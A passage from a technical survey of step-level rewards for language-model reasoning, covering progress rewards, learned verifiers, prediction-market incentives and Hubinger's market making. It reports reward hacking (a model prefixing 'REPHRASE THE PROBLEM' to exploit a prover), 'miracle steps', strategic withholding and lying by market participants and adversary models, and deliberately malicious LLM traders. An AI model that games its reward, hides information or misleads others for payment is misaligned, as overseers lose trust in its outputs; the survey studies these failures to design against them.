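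A toy task without estimation errors supports this argument. Setlur and colleagues trained a small network to write ten tokens that included a hidden five-token sequence, and gave the outcome reward only for the complete sequence. With progress rewards from a medium-strength prover, the network reached perfect accuracy in 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Only provers within a limited range of strengths helped.

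Their theorem about good provers is less reliable. It states that the improvement from one small update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages, provided that these don't conflict too much with the model's own. The proof loses a minus sign when it combines two terms. With learning rate η, the first-order improvement is actually

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A^\pi)^2 + \alpha A^\pi A^\mu\big],$$

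averaged over the states and steps that the model visits. This follows because the update multiplies each step's probability by roughly $1 + \eta(A^\pi + \alpha A^\mu)$, apart from a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The prover's variance does not appear. If the model is equally likely to fail after every available step, then favouring the steps that the prover prefers brings no immediate gain in that state.

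The benefit can come later, once the model has learned to finish from the better position. That fits Setlur and colleagues' explanation of their experiments, that progress rewards improve exploration. The corrected formula also weakens their claim about best-of-K provers. When success is rare, such a prover's advantages are about $K$ times the model's own, so the first-order improvement grows with $K$, not $K^2$. The prover then acts mainly as a higher learning rate for hard problems.

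#### Gains in search and training

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on the MATH dataset with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained verifiers to predict the chance of success and measured progress as the difference between predictions.

In one set of experiments, the verifier guided a *beam search*, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. The search was more than 8 per cent more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with an outcome verifier. The abstract reports that it used computation 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently, while the results section reports 5 to 10 times. Part of the advantage comes from searching step by step, but for the 9-billion-parameter model, progress rewards were still eight times as compute-efficient as a beam search that used only the model's own chance of success.

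Best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Among ordinary models, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than that model was for itself. The combined score also predicted final correctness better than the estimated success chance alone. An exact success chance would be the best possible predictor, so some of the gain in search probably comes from correcting errors in the verifier.

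Reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised the accuracy of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by 11 and 15 per cent over their starting points. Both ended more than 7 per cent ahead of models trained with outcome rewards, and they reached those models' accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The best prover for both was a 2-billion-parameter model that had not gone through reinforcement learning, even though the trained models soon overtook it. The smaller trained model was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts, which supports the exploration explanation.

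The sixfold saving leaves out the computation needed to build the verifier. Each verifier's training set had more than 300,000 partial solutions with 20 continuations each, or about six million continuations in total. By comparison, training the smaller model for 10,000 iterations at a batch size of 32 used about 320,000 responses. A developer who can reuse the verifier many times may make up for that extra computation, but the saving isn't sixfold once the verifier is included. The experiments also covered only one family of models and one mathematics dataset, with responses of at most 512 tokens.

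A further experiment shows why the reward should be progress rather than the prover's chance of success. When the bonus was a strong prover's chance of success, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This useless step earned a high reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards, even though the model often could not. For example, the model answered 104,005 when asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, but the correct number is 12,650.

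### Verifiers trained on outcomes

A learned verifier can estimate the chance of success without anyone labelling individual steps. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains one with squared error to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be right. Because squared error is a proper score, the best prediction is the true chance of success. The method then treats a large enough relative fall in the verifier's confidence as the first error and uses the resulting labels to train a step-level verifier.

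*Linking Process to Outcome* builds the connection between steps and outcomes into the verifier. Its method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), predicts $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution has avoided every such error, and the reward for each step, are

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k), \qquad r_t = \log(1 - h_t) = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1}.$$

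If a solution has three steps with error chances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, then $S_3 = 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.684$. The rewards add up to log 0.684, or about −0.38.

No step can earn a positive reward, so padding a solution with extra steps can't increase its total reward. But $S_t$ can never rise, so if the verifier mistakes a repairable slip for a fatal error, the model cannot recover the lost reward by correcting the slip. The rewards also favour short solutions if the verifier underestimates the risk of doing a lot in one step.

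The paper derives these rewards from potential-based shaping, but they add up to $\log S_T$, where $S_T$ is the verifier's estimate for the complete solution. In the experiments without answer checking, there is no outcome reward to preserve, and this total is the whole objective. With answer checking, it is a second objective alongside the outcome reward. In both cases, the model can gain reward by exploiting any error in the final estimate.

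Choosing among finished solutions is a mild test for such faults, because more candidates give the verifier more chances to overrate a wrong solution. When CRM learned only from final answers, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 47.0 per cent with 8 candidates per problem to 38.2 per cent with 128. When it also learned where the first error occurred, its accuracy rose from 53.0 to 56.6 per cent over the same range. Labelling the first error in a tenth of the wrong solutions was enough to reach 47.6 per cent with 128 candidates.

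PRIME (2025) also uses a verifier trained on final answers, but gets its step rewards from the ratio of two language models' probabilities. One, $\pi_\phi$, is the verifier, and the other, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed reference model. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Over a whole response, these token rewards add up to β times the response's log-ratio, and PRIME trains $\pi_\phi$ so that this sum predicts whether the answer is right. The rewards are called *implicit* because nobody labels them. They telescope, but again to a learned prediction rather than a constant. PRIME keeps retraining $\pi_\phi$ on newly checked answers, which gives the policy less time to exploit any one fault but requires an answer checker.

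The table summarises reinforcement learning results from *Linking Process to Outcome* for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The larger tests are MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and the smaller ones are AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

| Training reward | Average on larger tests | Average on smaller tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| PURE, without answer checks | 47.8% | 36.6% |
| CRM, without answer checks | 52.4% | 44.7% |
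| Answer checks only | 50.9% | 36.4% |
| PRIME, with answer checks | 50.5% | 38.6% |
| PURE, with answer checks | 54.6% | 38.9% |
| CRM, with answer checks | 55.2% | 44.1% |

CRM clearly leads the methods that don't use answer checks. It beats answer checks alone by only 1.4 percentage points on the larger tests, and with answer checks it leads PURE by 0.6. It looks much better on the smaller tests, but they contain only about 100 problems in total. PRIME's average covers mixed results, since it beat answer checks alone by 5.0 points on MATH500 but trailed them by 9.2 on Minerva Math.

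### Search queries and documents

Search agents raise a further difficulty, because the estimate can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of a search. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, try to isolate the value of each query by comparing the documents it found with documents found for other questions. Let $a$ be the known answer, $D_t$ the real documents and $D'_j$ the $j$-th of $N$ random sets. The score for query $t$ is

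$$\text{IG}_t = \log \pi(a \mid \dots, D_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi(a \mid \dots, D'_j),$$

where the log-probabilities are averages per answer token and come from the model in training. The comparison uses random documents because removing the documents altogether would also change the length and layout of the text. These scores don't telescope exactly, since each one compares a real search with an imaginary search at the same step, and not with the estimate before the search.

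The text after each search includes a summary that the model writes, and the comparison replaces this summary along with the documents. If the model puts a memorized answer in the summary, a useless query can get a high score. The method adds the score only to the credit for the query's tokens, so it doesn't directly reward writing such summaries, but it can still credit a useless query.

Liang and colleagues needed several corrections to keep training stable. With full penalties for negative scores, the model could learn never to search, so they multiply negative scores by 0.1. Removing the penalties entirely worked less well. They also ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5, compress very large ones, and divide each score by the length of the query to keep the model from collecting more reward by writing needlessly long queries.

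The gains over good baselines are small. Across seven question sets, a 3-billion-parameter model gave exactly correct answers 43.0 per cent of the time. This was 0.9 percentage points better than GiGPO, another method with step-level credit, and 1.6 points better than the best method that rewards only whole attempts. The extra reward added about 6.4 per cent to training time, which even a small gain may justify.

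*CIGPO* reports a larger gain against a much weaker baseline. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose documents for questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. After 50 training steps, the average F1 score was 0.429 with information rewards and 0.430 with plain GRPO. GRPO then collapsed, and by step 150 all its responses were badly formatted. *CIGPO* reached 0.518 at step 200.

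The paper attributes GRPO's failure to groups in which every attempt got the same format penalty, leaving no training signal. That explains why the model didn't recover, but not why badly formatted responses rose from 21 to 90 per cent between steps 50 and 100, when many groups still contained better attempts. Each group had only two attempts, which makes GRPO's updates very noisy, and the paper did not test larger groups. The experiment suggests that information rewards can stabilise a fragile training run, but it doesn't show that training with them outperforms stable training without them. *CIGPO*'s own share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2 to 15.0 per cent between steps 100 and 200.

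### Good questions that earn nothing

An agent's own estimate can also miss the value of information that the agent doesn't know how to use. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's task into choosing what to ask and updating its beliefs after the reply. Weakness in either skill can keep the other from improving, a trap the paper calls *information self-locking*. If the agent ignores informative replies, good questions earn no credit because they don't lead to better results. If it asks poor questions, it gets little practice in using good replies.

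They tested the first half of the explanation by keeping each sequence of questions and replies fixed and changing only how beliefs were updated. In one task the agent inferred a user's preferences, and in the other it questioned a simulated patient. With a stronger updating method, such as a hand-written rule or a more capable model, informative questions correlated much more strongly with final reward. The agent's weak updating had hidden the value of its questions.

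Outcome training can make an agent rely less on the replies it receives. When Zou and colleagues replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown", accuracy before training fell from 41.25 to 30.50 per cent. After training, it fell only from 61.00 to 55.50 per cent. The trained agent was more accurate, but it got less of that accuracy from the conversation and stuck more closely to its first judgement.

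Step rewards based on the agent's own probability for the answer would have the same problem, because that probability doesn't change when the agent ignores the reply. A stronger estimator could identify the good question, much as a prover can identify a good step that the model cannot yet follow up. Here too, the extra credit changes the average update only if it is immediate.

Zou and colleagues use a simpler signal in their method, AREW, which marks a question as good if the reply contains new information and bad if it does not. AREW can also mark a belief update as good if the agent's confidence in the true answer rose and bad if it fell. It then adds credit to the good steps in an attempt and subtracts the same total from the bad ones. This leaves the outcome reward unchanged but alters the policy update, because each adjustment depends on the step just taken. An agent could therefore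 learn to prefer questions that reveal new but irrelevant facts.

With both kinds of mark, the method improved Qwen2.5-7B on all seven tasks in the main comparison with PPO. The model's score rose from 50.50 to 61.25 on the medical task, from 21.33 to 42.33 on the harder of two troubleshooting tasks, and from 18.33 to 80.33 on one version of the preference task.

The size of the largest gain is uncertain. When Zou and colleagues reversed a random 10 per cent of the marks on that preference task, the score fell to 40.0, but with 20 per cent reversed it was 65.0. With half reversed, the marks carry no information, yet the score was still 30.3. Differences of 10 points or more between runs may therefore be partly luck, although luck is a less likely explanation for the improvement across all seven tasks.

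## Several reasoners taking turns: withholding and misleading

In most of the schemes so far, one model takes every step and receives every reward. In Hanson's markets, people take turns and keep their own payments, and some researchers now have several language models work on a question in a similar way. When agents take turns, each agent's best report depends on which rewards it receives and how many turns it gets.

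### Who receives the payments

If one agent receives every payment, the sum telescopes and only the last estimate affects the total, so the payments neither punish a dishonest middle estimate nor reward an honest one. A developer who wants to rely on the running estimate has to score each report separately, as Ye and colleagues did with their forecasting model. Each report is then best made honestly, as long as the model can't change the number of reports.

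If separate agents each act once, they all report honestly, but their reports may still fail to combine what they know. Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives an example in which two agents each see one of two random bits, and the market estimates the chance that the bits match. Neither bit is informative alone, so both agents honestly report 0.5 and the estimate never moves, although together they know the answer.

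A slight bias in the second bit fixes this. If that bit is 1 with probability 0.51, the first agent moves the estimate slightly up or down, and the second can work out the first bit from the direction. Under the logarithmic rule, the first agent earns about 0.0003 of the one bit available, and the second earns the rest. Conitzer also describes a mechanism in which agents report their information directly and a program computes the probability. This mechanism needs a full list of possible states of the world and an agreed prior over them, which is rarely practical.

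If separate agents act repeatedly, an early report changes what the others do next, and therefore how much reward remains. An agent may then gain more reward by delaying a report or misleading the others.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob each see a fair random bit, independent of the other's. The market estimates the chance that Y = 1, where Y is 1 only if both bits are 1. The estimate starts at 1/4. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again. The rule is logarithmic in base 2 with b = 1.

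If Alice reports honestly on her first turn, she moves the estimate to 1/2 when her bit is 1 and to 0 when it is 0. Bob then knows both bits and moves the estimate to the truth, which leaves Alice nothing to earn on her second turn. If she instead stays silent on her first turn, Bob knows only his own bit, and Alice makes the final correction. The table gives her expected earnings in bits.

| Alice's bit | Honest at once | Silent until her last turn |
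|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.500 |

Alice and Bob together earn 0.811 bits on average in either order, because the market always ends at the truth. Delay therefore only shifts money from Bob to Alice. This works even if Bob isn't naive. Alice does better by waiting whichever bit she has, so he learns nothing from her silence, and his best reply is an honest report based on his own bit.

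Alice could gain even more by lying if Bob trusted her. Suppose her bit is 0 but she moves the estimate to 1/2, as if it were 1. She knows that Y is 0, and she loses 0.585 bits by moving the estimate away from it. Half the time Bob's bit is 1, and he becomes nearly certain that Y = 1. If he raises the estimate to 0.99, Alice gains 6.64 bits by lowering it to 0. On average she gains 2.74 bits by lying, compared with 0.415 by being honest, and the gain from lying grows without limit as Bob's estimate approaches 1.

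Bob would not keep trusting Alice if he knew this. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) analyze the case where Alice can only report honestly or report that her bit is 1 on her first turn. With fair bits, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone) in which she falsely reports 1 a third of the time when her bit is 0. Bob therefore raises the estimate only to 3/4 when she reports 1 and his own bit is 1. Alice earns 0.415 bits on average, more than she would earn by being honest if Bob trusted her, but less than she would earn by staying silent.

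### When honesty is an equilibrium

The fixed total explains when an early honest report pays. Whatever Alice does not earn goes to Bob, so her best first report is the one that leaves Bob the least. Let A and B be their private signals and let X be Alice's first report. Write H(B | X) for the average uncertainty about B, in bits, that remains once X is known. If Bob knows Alice's strategy and her report is accurate given that strategy, his expected payment is

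$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, B) \;=\; H(B \mid X) - H(B \mid X, Y).$$

There are two simple cases.

- *The signals are independent once Y is known.* The last term is then H(B | Y), which Alice can't change. The more she reveals, the better anyone can predict Bob's signal, so the first term falls and Bob earns less. Alice should reveal everything at once.
- *The signals are independent outright.* The first term on the right is then H(B), which Alice can't change. The more she reveals, the smaller the last term becomes, so Bob earns more. Alice should reveal nothing.

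In the first case, both people observe effects of the same cause. Chen and colleagues give the example of customers judging whether a batch of products contains good materials, when each has seen whether one product broke. In the second case, the signals themselves determine the outcome, as votes determine an election.

The next table compares the example with the two bits to one in which Y is a fair bit and Alice and Bob each have a separate reading of Y that is right 90 per cent of the time. All figures are expected earnings in bits.

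| | Both bits must be 1 | Two readings of one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, honest at once | 0.311 | 0.531 |
| Alice, silent until her last turn | 0.500 | 0.211 |
| Alice and Bob together | 0.811 | 0.742 |

Chen and colleagues prove general versions of both results for yes-or-no questions under the logarithmic rule. They assume that participants care only about their expected payments and agree on how the signals relate to the outcome. If the signals are independent given the outcome, and every signal changes its holder's belief in a different way, the only equilibrium is for everyone to report honestly right away, for any finite number of participants and turns.

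If the signals are unconditionally independent, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium once anyone trades more than once. When trading has no set end, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades, because the second-to-last person to reveal something would rather bluff and trade again later. This result assumes that each person's signal matters whatever signals the others hold. The two-bit example doesn't meet that condition, since Alice's bit is irrelevant when Bob's is 0, but lying is still advantageous there.

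Dimitrov and Sami, who also co-wrote *Gaming Prediction Markets*, had earlier studied two partly informed traders under the same rule. They proved that "under generic conditions" it is not an equilibrium for each trader to make the report that is best for the current turn alone. A designer therefore needs to know how the participants' information is related before assuming that they will be honest in repeated play.

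### Substitutes and complements

Many situations mix the two simple cases. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, describe these with two terms from economics. Signals are *substitutes* if each is worth less the more one knows of the others, and *complements* if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither is much use alone.

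A signal's value here is the expected improvement it brings in the score, so the same signals can be substitutes under one scoring rule but not under another. The strong version of the definition requires the comparison to hold for partial information too, such as a noisy hint about someone's signal. This matters because a participant can reveal part of what they know.

Chen and Waggoner prove that, in every equilibrium, participants rush to reveal what they know if the signals are strict strong substitutes and wait as long as they can if the signals are strict strong complements. The converses also hold. For instance, if signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of turns no equilibrium reveals everything immediately.

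Chen and Waggoner show that a designer cannot always choose a scoring rule that makes a given set of signals substitutes. Conitzer's matching bits are an example. Under any strictly proper rule, either bit alone is worth nothing, but the second is valuable once the first is known, so the bits can't be substitutes.

An expert who forecasts repeatedly can still have an incentive to be honest when new information keeps arriving. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, study an expert who always has a more accurate signal than the market about a quantity such as a future price. Both signals follow random walks that end at the true value. Under the logarithmic rule, the expert does best by publishing an honest forecast whenever a new signal arrives.

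Ban (2017), in *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions*, goes further and states that the logarithmic rule makes every forecast honest, in any order of turns, if all signals are jointly normal and everyone knows their variances. This can't be true of all such signals. Suppose Alice and Bob know almost nothing about a quantity beforehand, and each measures it with an error of variance 1. If their errors have a correlation of −0.9, the average of their measurements has an error variance of only 0.05.

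Alice now shifts her first report by *c*. With natural logarithms, she loses c²/2 on average by doing this. Bob trusts her, so the average he reports is off by c/2, and Alice gains (c/2)²/(2 × 0.05) = 2.5c² by correcting it. If the errors were independent, she would gain only c²/4 from the same correction, less than she lost by lying. So the theorem needs another condition, and requiring independent errors would bring it close to Chen and colleagues' honest case.

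### Making delay expensive

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later changes by multiplying the payments by a further factor δ, below 1, after each round of trading. In the two-bit example, silence would then earn Alice 0.5δ if Bob still learned nothing from it. An immediate honest report earns her 0.208 when her bit is 1, so δ would have to be below about 0.42 for her to prefer honesty to silence whichever bit she holds.

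A milder discount limits the damage from bluffing without stopping all of it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for two people with independent signals, the expected gap between the market's estimate and the full-information estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of trades in any equilibrium. The proof excludes cases like the matching bits, where neither person has a reason to move the estimate first. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* also recommends a discounted rule over two other mechanisms, as suitable for almost all forecasting settings. A University of Michigan article, *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, describes a similar proposal by Dimitrov and Sami to charge participants for later trades.

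Unfortunately, discounting reduces the reward even for information that a reasoner honestly obtains late. It also stops the intermediate scores from cancelling, as it does with step rewards.

### Stakes outside the market

Even a person who reports only once may lie if the report affects something else they care about. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor chooses the hall.

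Suppose the mayor will choose the hall if the forecast is above 50 per cent, and the forecaster believes 40. Under the quadratic rule with stakes *b*, a report just above 50 lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.02*b*, so the forecaster has a reason to lie if moving the ceremony is worth more than that to them. Raising the stakes helps here, but no finite stakes remove the incentive to lie for every belief. A forecaster who believes 49.9 per cent can get the ceremony moved by giving up about 0.000002*b* in expected score.

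Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the outside benefit from the payment:

$$\text{payment} = S(r, y) - \text{benefit to the expert of the decision that } r \text{ leads to}.$$

The expert's payment and outside benefit then add up to the proper score $S(r, y)$, so honest reporting is again the expert's best strategy. But the mayor has to know what the decision is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows this only roughly, the remedy limits how far the forecaster will misreport but doesn't remove the incentive. A scoring rule that penalises errors more heavily near the decision threshold can tighten this limit. In a market with several such experts, the sponsor may also have to pay each of them more to ensure they take part.

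### Estimates that choose the action

The problem gets worse when the forecasts are about the actions themselves. In a *decision market* (Hanson's term), participants estimate how well each possible action would turn out, and the sponsor uses the estimates to choose an action. The sponsor sees only the result of that action, so can't score the forecasts for the others.

Suppose the market gives action 1 a 0.70 chance of success and action 2 a 0.30 chance, while an expert believes the true chances are 0.80 and 0.60. Payments follow the quadratic rule with b = 1. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the sponsor takes action 1 and the expert's expected payment is 0.02. If the expert instead reports 0.50 for action 1 and 0.60 for action 2, the sponsor takes action 2 and the expected payment rises to 0.18. The false estimate is never tested because action 1 isn't taken, and the sponsor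 gets a 0.60 chance of success instead of 0.80.

The standard remedy is for the sponsor to take every action with some positive probability and divide each payment by the probability of the action taken. The probabilities then cancel out of the expected payments, so honesty earns 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20 on average and the lie earns 0.02. But if the sponsor takes the better-looking action 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, payments for the worse-looking action become 20 times as large, whether positive or negative. When that action could be disastrous, even a small chance of taking it may be unacceptable.

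Participants may also be able to change the outcome. Boutilier mentions work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can do this after making their reports. Like a model rewarded for forecasting its own success, such an expert may earn more by causing the less expected result. If the market gives a project a 0.90 chance of success under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor would have to add a bonus of at least 3.17 bits for success to remove the incentive for sabotage. The sponsor would have to offer this bonus to everyone who could interfere.

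### Market making with language models

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a training method for questions whose answers nobody can look up. One language model, acting as the market, predicts what a human will believe after hearing all the arguments. Another, the *adversary*, writes an argument intended to change that prediction as much as possible. The first model makes a new prediction in light of the argument, and the two continue until the prediction stops changing. Developers would then use the first model to answer questions and discard the adversary.

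The timing problem is especially severe for the adversary because it acts repeatedly. A market scoring rule rewards changes that improve the estimate and penalizes changes that worsen it, but this method rewards a shift in either direction, so the rewards for moving the estimate up and then back down don't cancel.

Suppose the human is estimating how many of 100 fair coins landed heads, and the adversary can reveal coins to them. Revealing all the coins at once moves the estimate away from 50 by about 4 on average. Revealing them one at a time moves it up or down by 0.5 per coin, for a total of 50. An adversary that cared about its total reward would therefore release information in small pieces. Hubinger recognises this problem and requires the adversary to be myopic, so that it tries only to maximise the reward for its current argument.

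A myopic adversary can still mislead if a false argument would shift the human's belief more than a true one. Hubinger suggests letting the adversary question a saved copy of its earlier self. Exposing its own earlier lie would cause another large shift and earn the adversary a reward, and lies should eventually stop having a lasting effect on the prediction. This depends on lies being easier to expose than to tell, and Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones.

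A reader commenting on *AI safety via market making* objects that the method requires more of the human than *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers. Suppose a human who can add only two numbers at a time has to judge the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the models can repeatedly halve the list and follow the half they disagree about, which takes about ten rounds. In market making, the human has to reach the right sum from the arguments alone, which would take about a thousand additions.

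Hubinger replied that an argument could include the first model's own predictions for the two halves, so that the human would only have to add them. The reader answered that this works for sums because each half is a simpler problem, and the chain of simpler problems ends in something a human can check. Many questions can't be broken down this way, and for those, two wrong predictions might support each other.

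### Two tests with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, implemented a version of market making using prompts, without training. A model gave a judgement with a probability, and a second copy wrote an argument to shift it. They repeated this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or until the first copy had made ten judgements. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first judgement to the last, in percentage points, for 16 models from three families.

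| Test | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Medium-sized Qwen3 models gained the most. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by 11 to 18 points on every test. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, although Gho and colleagues conclude that market making consistently improves it. They also report that market making's final accuracy was up to 8 per cent higher than debate's.

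We can learn little about incentives from these results, because no model received a reward for shifting an estimate or for predicting well. The gain is also measured against the model's first judgement, so some of it may come from having more chances to think. Gho and colleagues note that they assumed good faith and did not test deceptive traders.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used a real logarithmic market scoring rule. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traded on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question was right. Each copy had three turns per question and kept its winnings for later questions. The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market brought no large benefit.

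The copies tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation ρ between their errors was about 0.70. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.70} \approx 1.4.$$

Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. Accuracy stayed about the same from 5 copies to 40. Mixing different models helped more, because the errors of models from different families had a correlation of only 0.40. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to *preference optimisation*, a training stage that teaches a model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in this stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

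Begin and colleagues also instructed some traders to bet against the truth. With five honest and five malicious copies, the market was right 59.2 per cent of the time, and a debate among the same copies was right 67.3 per cent of the time. With one honest copy and nine malicious ones, the market was right more often than the debate, at 59.6 per cent compared with 44.0 per cent. One likely reason is that a trader can only move a price, whereas a debater can also persuade the others with a misleading argument.

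The experiment doesn't test whether language models would withhold information or bluff for profit. The traders were copies of one model, and each followed a fixed rule of buying shares only when its stated confidence was above the current price. They also had little to withhold, since copies that read the same question have almost no private information.

The two small games with Alice and Bob would make a better test. Researchers could give two models a private bit each, train both on their total payments, and compare how they play the two games. If the models learn to act strategically, the first player should hold back in the game where both bits must be 1 and report at once in the game where both bits are readings of the same fact.

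## Whether outcome incentives should be preserved

Potential-based shaping lets a developer reward reasoning steps without changing which behaviour is best under the outcome reward. Preserving the outcome incentives is only worth doing if the outcome reward is a good target. Some researchers think it usually is, at least compared with the alternatives, while others want to train AI systems with as little pressure from outcomes as possible.

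### The case for preservation

The argument for preserving outcome incentives has three premises.

1. Checking the outcome is a more reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad than any available judge of individual steps.
2. Training exploits errors in whatever reward it maximises, so adding a less reliable judge's scores to the goal gives the model more errors to exploit.
3. Step rewards can help a model learn without becoming part of the goal.

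If all three are true, step rewards should guide learning without changing the goal. Some training runs collapsed into padding when developers added up PRM scores, which is good evidence that training exploits a judge's errors. Potential-based shaping shows that step rewards can leave the goal unchanged, although they then usually act only as a baseline.

The claim about reliability is harder to defend. A program that compares a model's last number with the correct answer, 77, almost always grades the answer correctly, but it is a much less reliable test of whether the model reasoned well. Many developers care about both the answer and the reasoning.

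### Right answers from bad reasoning

A step reward that preserves outcome incentives also preserves every flaw in the outcome reward. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two 6s, which reaches the right answer by an invalid method. An answer checker gives this solution full reward, as it does the one that counted 4 and 9 as primes, and an invariant scheme keeps it among the best solutions. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a similar case in physics, where a model chose the right option despite misreading a picture of two magnets. The model thought a north pole faced a south pole, so the magnets would attract, but the picture showed two south poles, which repel.

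*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a step-by-step check of 1,000 solutions generated by the model Qwen3-8B. In solutions with right answers, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, while 49.9 per cent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. These figures are probably rough. The check found no wrong step in some solutions with wrong answers, so it may have missed errors.

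Over many attempts, outcome rewards discourage a wrong step if it makes the right answer less likely, reinforce it if it makes the right answer more likely, and do neither if it makes no difference.

A wrong step can help when the model already has some idea of the answer. Mang and colleagues studied a 4-billion-parameter model after training on outcome rewards and found what they call *miracle steps*, where a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the right result. When they made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of the problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of the answers.

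Suppose deriving the answer works 80 per cent of the time on the training problems, while jumping to a half-remembered answer works 85 per cent of the time. The outcome reward favours jumping, and so does any scheme that preserves outcome incentives, even though jumping to remembered answers will fail on new problems.

Mang and colleagues instead changed the goal by training the model with a judge that scored each complete solution against a marking scheme for that problem and penalised unjustified jumps. On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained on outcomes alone found a right answer with sound reasoning for 26.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 62.6 per cent for the model trained with the judge. The share of problems with any right answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, also rose from 57.9 to 83.9 per cent. The AIME has only 30 problems, but the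 new reward also did better on three other test sets. Training with a judge can therefore produce a model that gets more answers right than training with an answer checker, even when the judge is less reliable at checking answers.

### Judging the process instead

Some researchers would go further and stop using outcomes as the main training signal. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for the research organisation Ought. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise a whole system for its final results, and its parts do whatever improves those results. At the other, people break a task into steps they understand and train the system to do each step well. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because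 they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

One of their reasons is that many important tasks have no outcomes to learn from. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast before training on it, and policy advice and theoretical research have similar problems.

Their other reason is safety. Developers can rarely specify everything that matters about an outcome, so a capable system may eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. On this view, a step reward that preserves outcome incentives also preserves this risk. If no outcome measure drives the training, the system has none to game, which Ought calls "safety by construction". A business adviser trained this way would learn to make decisions that look good in advance to a well-equipped human supervisor, instead of decisions that turned out to be profitable.

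Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric. They note that end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in vision and language research. A reader commented on their essay that anyone who runs a process-based system will face strong pressure to optimise it for the outcome.

### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and *trace error*, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Human raters checked the steps for 200 problems per model.

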